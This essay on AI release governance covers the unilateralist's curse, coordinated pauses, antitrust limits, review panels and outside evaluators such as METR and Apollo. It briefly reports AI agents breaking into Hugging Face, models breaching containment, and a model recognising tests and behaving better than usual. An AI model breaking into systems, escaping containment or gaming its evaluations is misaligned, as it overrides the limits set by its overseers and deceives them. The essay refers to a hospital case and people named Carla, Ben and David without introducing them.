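Suppose several developers have each built a model of the same kind, and the model is in fact too dangerous to release. Each developer tests its own model and decides alone, and each has some probability *p* of wrongly concluding that the model is safe. A single developer therefore holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If the judgments are independent, the probabilities multiply, and all *n* developers hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them releases the model is whatever remains:

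1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release a model, the chance that at least one releases it is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this effect in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Everyone in their model is careful and wants what is best for the world, but the group still acts too often because the most optimistic member decides for all of them. One of their examples is hydrogen bomb design. Only four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, a magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was feeding the Cold War.

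The full-size copies of GPT-2 are a small example from AI. Leahy judged that he should withhold his, but the public could get such a model anyway because the Brown graduates had judged otherwise and released theirs. GPT-2 may or may not have been dangerous enough for this to matter.

Real developers also differ in how careful they are. This is a serious problem for voluntary norms, which help little if only developers who were already cautious follow them. If four developers each misjudge a dangerous model 2% of the time and a fifth does so 40% of the time, the chance that at least one releases it is about 45%. If the careful four never made a mistake, it would still be 40%.

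The formula exaggerates the danger if developers tend to make the same mistakes. They hire from the same pool of researchers and use many of the same tests, so a flaw in a popular test could mislead all of them at once. If their judgments always agreed, the chance of a wrongful release would stay at 10% however many developers there were. If five developers reached a shared judgment half the time and judged independently otherwise, it would be about 25%. But a shared mistake is worse, because everyone releases together, without a cautious competitor whose refusal might have warned the public.

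The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one developer can block a release. Suppose five developers each have a veto over a model that is good for the world. If each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 41% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council. Requiring every developer to be comfortable before anyone releases a model would therefore replace wrongful releases with wrongful restrictions.

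A majority vote does much better on both counts. It goes wrong only if at least three of the five are wrong, and the chance of that is below 1% if their judgments are independent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest voting as one remedy. If a vote is impossible, a developer can imagine how it would go and act on the result. Developers can also share their evidence before deciding, although some evidence is dangerous to share, or each can demand a wider margin of safety than it would if it alone could act. Under all of these remedies, a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe is expected to hold it back because others disagree.

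It is unclear who should vote on releasing a frontier model. If only companies able to build one can vote, that excludes everyone who thought such models were a bad idea and never tried to build them, as well as the hospital patients who would bear the losses.

Bostrom and colleagues raise another objection themselves. Much progress has come from people who ignored their peers' opinions, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably have lost a vote among officials on whether to leak the Pentagon Papers. They answer that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember than failed ones, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that some excess of it did good. Neither answer is conclusive. An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes up the objection. For frontier models, the case for deference seems strongest where a mistake is permanent, as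 with published weights, and weaker for a hosted model that the developer can switch off.

Scientists have sometimes shown this kind of restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the research. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* contrasts this with AI, where commercial rivals have far more to lose by waiting than scientific rivals did.

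### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The statement warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. The signers said intense competitive pressure discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development.

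Support was broad for a profession with little organisation. A copy of the list of signatories saved on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 names. A day later, thezvi counted 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement as companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives.

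The statement is weak as a professional norm, though. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it does not call for a pause and that the signers disagree with one another. They asked for a way to slow research without saying when anyone should use it, and they did not promise to refuse work on a model they considered unsafe. On the first day, 267 signers, nearly a quarter of the total, were anonymous, and someone who is afraid to be seen supporting a rule can't easily hold colleagues to it.

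The companies' support also makes it harder to tell whose opinion the statement expresses. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That may have brought in signatures, but it is unusual for an employer to help write a statement of its own staff's professional ethics.

Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that a similar but more capable group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made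 little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he wrote that an extra year or two of studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, the only one a company can take without its rivals. Altman agreed to match that, and Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

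Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives make the dangers worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was then leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might benefit the leader. His objection is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pace of AI development, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

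Both texts deal mainly with the speed of development. Neither gives companies a test for whether to release a particular model, so people who signed the July statement could still have disagreed about GPT-6.1 Astra. The best-known acts of restraint that followed, OpenAI's shelving of that model and Anthropic's delay of a training run in November, were decisions by single companies.

### The pressure to defect

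The unilateralist's curse comes from honest mistakes, but competition would cause trouble even if nobody made any. Suppose two companies have each finished a model that both know is not quite safe. If both wait, neither gains or loses. If one releases alone, it gains $2 billion, and its rival loses $3 billion as customers leave. If both release, the resulting accidents leave each $1 billion worse off.

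Each company is better off releasing, whatever its rival does. So both release, and each ends up $1 billion worse off than if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Axios made in July. Sharing test results won't solve it, because both companies already know the model is unsafe. Anthropic made a similar argument about its competitors when it dropped its pause pledge in February.

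Companies can escape the dilemma if they can see whether the others are keeping the agreement and can penalize cheating. Norms alone do neither well. In 2022, OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft didn't notice that Microsoft was testing GPT-4 on the public. A company that broke a norm of restraint would face bad publicity, but it might accept that in exchange for months of extra sales.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the related work and the other developers are told, so that they can pause as well. Everyone resumes once suitable safeguards are in place. In the weakest version, pausing is voluntary and relies on public pressure. In stronger versions, developers sign an agreement, share an auditor, or have a legal duty to pause.

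Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But agreeing on this principle is easier than agreeing on whether a particular model has such capabilities.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to wait

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, regardless of justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to keep their best models off the market for six months, they would be restricting supply together, as a cartel does. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure but is also the form of cooperation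 most likely to cause antitrust problems.

Courts may strike down a professional norm even when its stated purpose is public safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from competing on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was unsafe. The rule concerned bidding rather than dangerous products, so the case doesn't settle how a court would treat an AI pause.

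A company can decide on its own to withhold a model without taking this legal risk, even if it hopes others will follow. It can also publish safety research and explain its reasons. The risk grows when companies promise one another to withhold models, and grows further if they punish those that don't. Unfortunately, a promise backed by penalties is also what would make a company trust its rivals to wait.

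Companies can reduce the uncertainty by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which, as ProMarket explains, gives them the government's view of a planned collaboration in advance. Another Lawfare article proposes that the department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. In February 2026, the two agencies opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors. In its comment, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, said the main test should be whether a collaboration is likely to hurt consumers, for instance by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Joint safety research could pass that test easily, but a joint pause would have more difficulty because it restricts output on purpose.

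Some critics don't want the law to allow AI companies to agree on pacing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would favour large, established companies over newcomers that can't bear the burdens. The suspicion is reasonable, but the safety argument could also be right, since the same delay might both prevent an attack and protect the leaders' market share. The terms of an agreement would matter a lot. The leaders would find it harder to abuse an agreement that let any company sell a model that passed a published test than one that limited everyone's progress.

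In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together on pacing anyway, and said coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. But state lawmakers can't exempt anyone from federal antitrust law. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and that regulation would be most effective because it also reaches companies unwilling to cooperate. A law requiring every developer to wait would make a private pact unnecessary, but President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown because he fears losing ground to China.

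## What would a multidisciplinary review panel add?

Under professional norms, each developer applies a shared principle to its own model. A review panel adds the judgment of people who didn't build the model. It is a standing group from several disciplines that judges individual release decisions. A panel for the invented hospital case might include a security engineer, a doctor, a lawyer and someone who knows which companies supply hospital software. Carla's worry that one attack could spread through shared suppliers would then come up before the release, even if nobody at the company had thought of it.

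### Three proposals

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) proposed what is often called the Stanford review board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) listed the choices a company faces when it sets up a board to promote its own ethical behaviour. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues) recommended that AI companies form Catastrophic Risk Review Boards from their own safety staff.

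| | Stanford review board | AI ethics board | Catastrophic Risk Review Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | People from universities, industry and civil society, including the developer | Often 10 to 20 people, with technical, ethical and legal expertise | At least one employee each from the technical safety, governance and security teams |
| Who appoints them | The authors leave this open | The company's directors or a special committee at first, then possibly the board itself | The company; in the authors' example, staff volunteer |
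| What triggers a review | A researcher's request for access to a model | A regular meeting, a company request, or an event such as a launch | A major decision to publish research or share a model |
| Evidence | The researcher's short proposal and answers to questions | Company reports, talks with staff, and outside reviews | The paper or model, plus a questionnaire about catastrophic risks |
| Voting rule | No vote; the chairs summarise at least three reviews | A vote, with the majority and quorum left open | Each company decides |
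| Binding? | No | Only if a contract makes it so | Each company decides |

The Stanford proposal concerned research access and did not cover product launches. A researcher who wanted to study whether a model has memorised private medical records, for example, would write two or three pages on what she hopes to learn, what access she needs and how she would manage the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review her request, and they could question her or negotiate over the access. The chairs would then recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer it. The developer could ignore the recommendation, but the wider community would see that it had done so.

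Liang and colleagues think it is easier to weigh benefits and risks when a decision concerns one researcher, one purpose and one kind of access. They hoped norms would emerge from a series of such decisions, much as judges build up case law. This approach doesn't suit public launches well, because a panel would have to judge all at once the uses of millions of people with different purposes.

Schuett and colleagues do consider launches. They offer several options because they think the right choices depend on the company. A board inside the company can get information more easily, but management can disband it. A separate legal body can make binding decisions if the company agrees by contract, but it still can't physically stop a launch. The worst legal consequence for a company that ignores its decision is liability under the contract, which might cost less than the company would earn from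 a few months of sales.

When they wrote, the only ethics board with binding power was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what stays on Facebook and Instagram. It had 22 members and a budget of $20 million a year. Meta paid the money into a trust several years in advance, which makes it harder for Meta to punish the board for an unwelcome decision. But Meta gives up very little when it has to restore a post, and a company that let outsiders block its best model would give up far more.

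Other boards have failed quickly. Google announced an outside AI council in 2019 and closed it a week later, after employees objected to some of the members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven members of the ethics board resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. According to Schuett and colleagues, Axon hadn't consulted the board first. The company paused the project within days, so an advisory board can have some influence by embarrassing its company, though it can't do so again once its members have resigned.

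The board that Wasil and colleagues recommend would first skim each case and exempt the harmless ones. They expected only three to ten decisions to need a full review at the rate companies were then publishing, and they suggested a time limit, such as two weeks. The board could recommend release, partial release, or no release.

The board that Wasil and colleagues propose is close to OpenAI's existing Safety Advisory Group, except that OpenAI's group consists of company leaders, while theirs would reserve places for people whose daily work is safety. Their board would cover several disciplines and could bring in outsiders when needed. But its members would still work for the company, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the leadership is excited about a model may fear retaliation for advising against it. They also suggest that an outside organisation might one day run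 a board for the whole industry.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union has set up a scientific panel under its AI Act to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's first 60 members on 1 June.

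Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission chooses up to 60 panel members from people who answer a public call. They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. They may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must declare their interests publicly. The ban applies only during their term, so former employees can serve. The European Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI. Such a panel would be hard to fill without former employees, because much of the knowledge about frontier models is inside the companies that build them.

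The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if a model seems to meet the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. A simple majority of the members, currently 31 of 60, must agree to the alert. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act on it or close it. An alert can lead the Commission to investigate and ask for changes, but the panel can't withdraw a model itself.

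The panel can also ask for a developer's documents through the AI Office. The member leading the work, called the rapporteur, first needs the support of a third of the panel, and the office may refuse. If the documents arrive, only the rapporteur and the members assigned to help, normally two, may read them. The other 57 would have to vote on an alert using public evidence and whatever those three could tell them.

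Panel members may start work on an alert without being asked, but the regulation provides pay only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so this work seems to be unpaid. The panel can raise alerts, but the regulation doesn't require developers to consult it before a launch.

So far the scientific panel has mostly helped the AI Office ask questions. It held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the members then contributed questions to the office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The office asked the companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether this had affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The Commission's account, published on 25 November, does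 not mention a qualified alert. The panel was then less than six months old, so this is little evidence of whether it will use its power to issue one.

### How much a vote can add

Suppose five people must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and each of them gets such questions right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is:

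10 × 0.7^3 × 0.3^2 + 5 × 0.7^4 × 0.3 + 0.7^5 ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five members are right. So the majority is right about 84% of the time, although no member is right more than 70% of the time. With 25 such members, it would be right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called Condorcet's jury theorem, in 1785. But if members are right less than half the time, the majority does worse than they do. If each of the five is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

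Independence is hard to achieve, and it fails if all five members rely on the developer's own test report. Suppose the report is sound 80% of the time. Each member is right 85% of the time when it is sound, but only 10% of the time when it is misleading, perhaps because the model recognised the tests and behaved better than usual. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70), but the majority is now right only about 78% of the time.

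Adding members doesn't solve this, because nearly all of them would make the same mistake if the report were misleading. A panel of 25 would still be right only about 80% of the time. In the extreme case, members simply repeat the report's conclusion and the vote adds nothing. Such a panel would gain more from having someone else run a second test than from adding 20 experts.

This can happen even if the company doesn't lie. Schuett and colleagues point out that it may unintentionally leave some things out or overemphasise others. It may also bury an important result in a long document. They recommend that boards compare several sources and get to know a few trusted employees, though part-time members may not have time to do this.

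The number of votes required also affects which mistakes a panel makes. If the five independent members from the earlier example are each right 70% of the time and a simple majority can block a model, they will block a dangerous one 84% of the time and a safe one 16% of the time. If blocking takes four votes, they will block a safe model only 3% of the time, but a dangerous one only 53% of the time.

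Schuett and colleagues warn that a high voting threshold or quorum can bias a board towards inaction. Inaction is cautious only if a model needs the panel's approval before release. If the model is released unless the panel objects, a deadlocked panel would let it through.

These calculations treat the members as interchangeable, but a multidisciplinary panel is useful because its members know different things. If only Carla knows about hospital suppliers, four colleagues who know less can outvote her, so she needs a chance to explain the problem before the vote. During discussion, though, people may defer to whoever is most senior or sounds most certain. A reasonable compromise is for members to write down their own judgments, discuss them, and then vote.

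Even a well-run vote can't show that David is wrong, because his objection is about who bears the risk, not about the estimates. A panel can decide whether his objection should prevail, but the jury theorem gives no reason to think a majority is more likely to be right about it.

### A biosecurity panel that changed its mind

Wasil and colleagues cite the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity as one inspiration for their proposal. The board advises the government on biological research that could also help someone cause harm. Its best-known case began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets because ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

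The teams had already submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* when the government asked the board to review them. The board's members included microbiologists, public health experts and a former judge. They unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government announced the recommendation on 20 December 2011. The board had no power to enforce it, but both journals held the papers back.

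Officials then struggled to find a way to give the missing details to the scientists and health authorities who needed them. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting of 22 people, many of them flu researchers, concluded that it would be better to publish both papers in full after a delay. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

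Since December, the board had seen a revised version of Fouchier's paper, which made it clearer that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. The board had also heard more about how knowing the mutations might help health workers recognise dangerous strains in nature. It deserves credit for reconsidering, which it could do only because the journals had held the details back.

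But the same facts show how much a panel's advice can depend on who prepares the evidence. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained in a letter that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers for the March meeting in a way that favoured publication. The National Institutes of Health had helped fund both studies and also provided the board's staff. The EU panel is in a somewhat similar position because the AI Office helps run its secretariat, although the office doesn't fund or sell the models it regulates.

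We still don't know whether the board was right in December or in March. No known outbreak has come from the papers, but that would probably be true whether publishing them was a reasonable gamble or a slightly reckless one. The review also came late, after the viruses had been made and the danger of a laboratory accident had begun. A panel that first meets when a model is ready for launch has the same problem, since the company's staff may already be using it. Wasil and colleagues therefore encourage researchers to consult their board early, particularly before large training runs.

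### How often the FDA overrules its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used panels on a much larger scale. Before it decides on a difficult drug or medical device, it often asks a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence and vote in public. The committee receives the company's case and a separate assessment by the agency's scientists, who often reanalyse the trial data. This reduces the problem of the shared report. FDA guidance from 2008 also recommends that members vote simultaneously, so that nobody can wait to see how a colleague votes. The FDA doesn't have to follow the committee's advice.

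In a 2019 article in *The Milbank Quarterly*, Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross examined 376 FDA advisory committee meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA disagreed with its advisers 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was stricter, for instance rejecting a product they had supported. It was more likely to disagree when the committee was divided.

In a 2023 study in *JAMA Health Forum*, C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues found a different pattern among drug committees from 2010 to 2021. They reported that the FDA granted approval after 97% of favourable votes on new drugs and about a third of unfavourable ones. The studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because Zhang and colleagues included medical devices and combined many kinds of decision, while these percentages are only for new drugs.

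Aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, is the best-known of the lenient cases. In November 2020, ten committee members voted that its most favourable trial was not good enough to be the main evidence that the drug worked, one was uncertain, and none voted yes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, and three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, co-wrote the 2023 study.

Neither study shows whether the agency or its advisers were right more often. Both show that an advisory vote can influence a decision, because the FDA usually followed it and the public could see when it didn't. An AI company would face different incentives. The FDA doesn't profit from drug sales, and people blame it when a drug it approved turns out to be dangerous. A developer profits from a release, so it would probably overrule advice to wait more often than advice to go ahead.

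A decision-maker can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's drug advisory committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021. The FDA may have had good reasons for holding fewer meetings, but the drop shows why a review panel shouldn't depend on an invitation from the company, which could then consult it only on easy decisions.

### What a panel would cost

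The best argument for a panel is that developers lack much of the knowledge needed for contested decisions. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release, for example, people who maintain free software or run hospital computer systems could have told the company what smaller organisations stood to lose. The EU rules allow for this kind of contribution, since the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside groups if at least three members ask.

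A panel would slow decisions. Members of outside panels usually have other jobs, and Meta's Oversight Board has to give eight weeks' notice of an ordinary in-person meeting, though it can call a remote one with two days' notice or less. In the EU, if the panel needs documents before it can issue an alert, the AI Office may take two weeks over that request and two more over the alert, not including the time the company takes to answer or the members take to vote. That wait may be acceptable before a launch, but it is far too long once a hosted model is helping attackers. A company needs to be able to suspend a model at once and let the panel review the decision afterwards.

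Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because so few people understand frontier models. Employees know the most, but their careers depend on the company. Outside experts may want research access or a future job at the company, and some may work for a rival. Zhang and colleagues found no link between committee members' conflicts of interest and the FDA's disagreements with its committees. This is mildly reassuring, but it leaves open whether conflicts changed how the members voted.

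A panel that serves one company also does little about the unilateralist's curse, since another developer with a more optimistic panel can still release a similar model. Schuett and colleagues suggest that one outside board could work for several companies. That would pool judgments across the industry, but a single mistake by the board could then affect every developer at once. If the companies agreed to obey the board, they might face the same antitrust problems as a joint pause.

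Secrecy is sometimes necessary. A panel that reviews a hacking model may see details of flaws that nobody has fixed. But an advisory panel has little influence if its advice stays secret, because it puts pressure on a company mainly through public criticism and resignations. Liang and colleagues recommend openness by default, with exceptions for compelling reasons. A panel could publish its vote and a summary of its reasons while leaving out anything that would help an attacker. This would be more than the public gets from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

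The hardest problem is probably responsibility. Liang and colleagues say one attraction of a board for developers is that it would relieve them of sole responsibility for setting release standards. That may persuade companies to take part, but it is also worrying, because after a wrongful release the company could say that the experts had approved it, and the experts could say that they had only given advice. Schuett and colleagues add that a company's own teams may check a model less carefully if they expect the board to catch what they miss.

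To keep accountability clear, a named executive could answer the panel's advice in writing and remain responsible for the release whether or not the panel agreed. The panel also needs some oversight, especially if its decisions are binding. Schuett and colleagues mention a possible central body to oversee the various boards but leave its design to later research.

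## What can outside evaluators and auditors do when they disagree?

An outside evaluator is a person or body independent of the developer that tests a model or inspects the developer's safety work. Evaluators can get much more direct access to the evidence than the European panel can, in some cases by working inside the company. An auditor does similar work but checks the company against a written standard.

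Suppose an evaluator in the invented hospital case agrees with Ben that the model is too dangerous, and the company plans to release it anyway. Her options depend on whether she can see the evidence, publish her disagreement, force a written answer from someone in charge, and stop the release. A company can grant one of these powers without the others. For example, it might let her see everything but publish nothing, so she can only complain in private. Being free to publish is also less useful if she has seen very little, because the company can reply that she doesn't know the facts.

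### METR inside Anthropic

Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees got company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff can talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built.

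According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto a METR report but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that carries out limited reviews, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes.

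Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories it described in October.

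Anthropic's reason may be good, since a method for faster AI research could make the AI race worse. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Readers still have to trust METR about what the evidence showed, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic.

METR had already shown that it was willing to disagree in public. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, but METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been true, even though the reasons given for it were not good enough.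 METR could criticize those reasons publicly, but it had no power to delay anything until they improved.

### OpenAI's narrower terms

Altman had promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess monitoring and alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training and publish findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more like a contractor than an inspector.

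The assessors can see some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and saved copies of unfinished models. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but these details come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

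Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She pointed out that none of the assessors can read the Slack messages OpenAI employees send one another. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

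Apollo's terms are the clearest, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of them. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential evidence, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for conversations is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo that a manager cut a safety test short, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This comes close to letting Apollo force an answer, although readers might learn only that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

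Employees also need to feel safe enough to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, and that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, but an evaluator who can talk only to approved staff would struggle to check this.

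thezvi welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. On the published terms, that seems right, since employees don't normally need approval before they discuss work with a colleague. The programme also came too late to affect OpenAI's latest launch. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale the day after the announcement.

| Arrangement | See the evidence | Publish a disagreement | Force a written answer | Stop a release |
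|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Much like an employee, with exceptions | Yes, subject to redactions | No announced power | No announced power |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Limited reviews | Only with Anthropic's approval | No announced power | No announced power |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, data and staff | Yes, subject to redactions and the rule on conversations | Can ask for confirmation and report a refusal | No announced power |
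| Auditors under the White House accord | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | Not yet settled | No announced power |

### The White House accord and two state measures

Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes the one-page accord of 29 September as promising that "independent auditors" will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior federal officials that President Trump created in October, met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of its board should aim to meet by the January date to review compliance.

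The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards are due. CNA's account also doesn't mention a right to publish. Scott Kupor, one of the Force's leaders, suggested in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors could report to company boards while government officials checked compliance and took enforcement action. If so, an auditor who disagreed with a release might be able to warn the directors and the government without the public finding out. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found that nothing yet gave the Force a role in enforcing the accord.

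Two state measures address narrower problems. California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits. A register can help people find out who is doing this work, but it doesn't give auditors access to developers. Annual audits do give them access at a fixed interval, which is suitable for checking whether a company follows its own procedures but too slow for most contested releases. OpenAI made its three decisions about the Astra models between September and November 2026, and a yearly audit could easily have come after all of them. An audit would matter more if passing it gave the developer a defence in court, as it would under some certification proposals.

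### "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that access and publication do not amount to control. It defines control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or limit the action in time to change the outcome, and who must answer for failing to act. A working shutdown switch is no use if everyone thinks someone else is responsible for using it.

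They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

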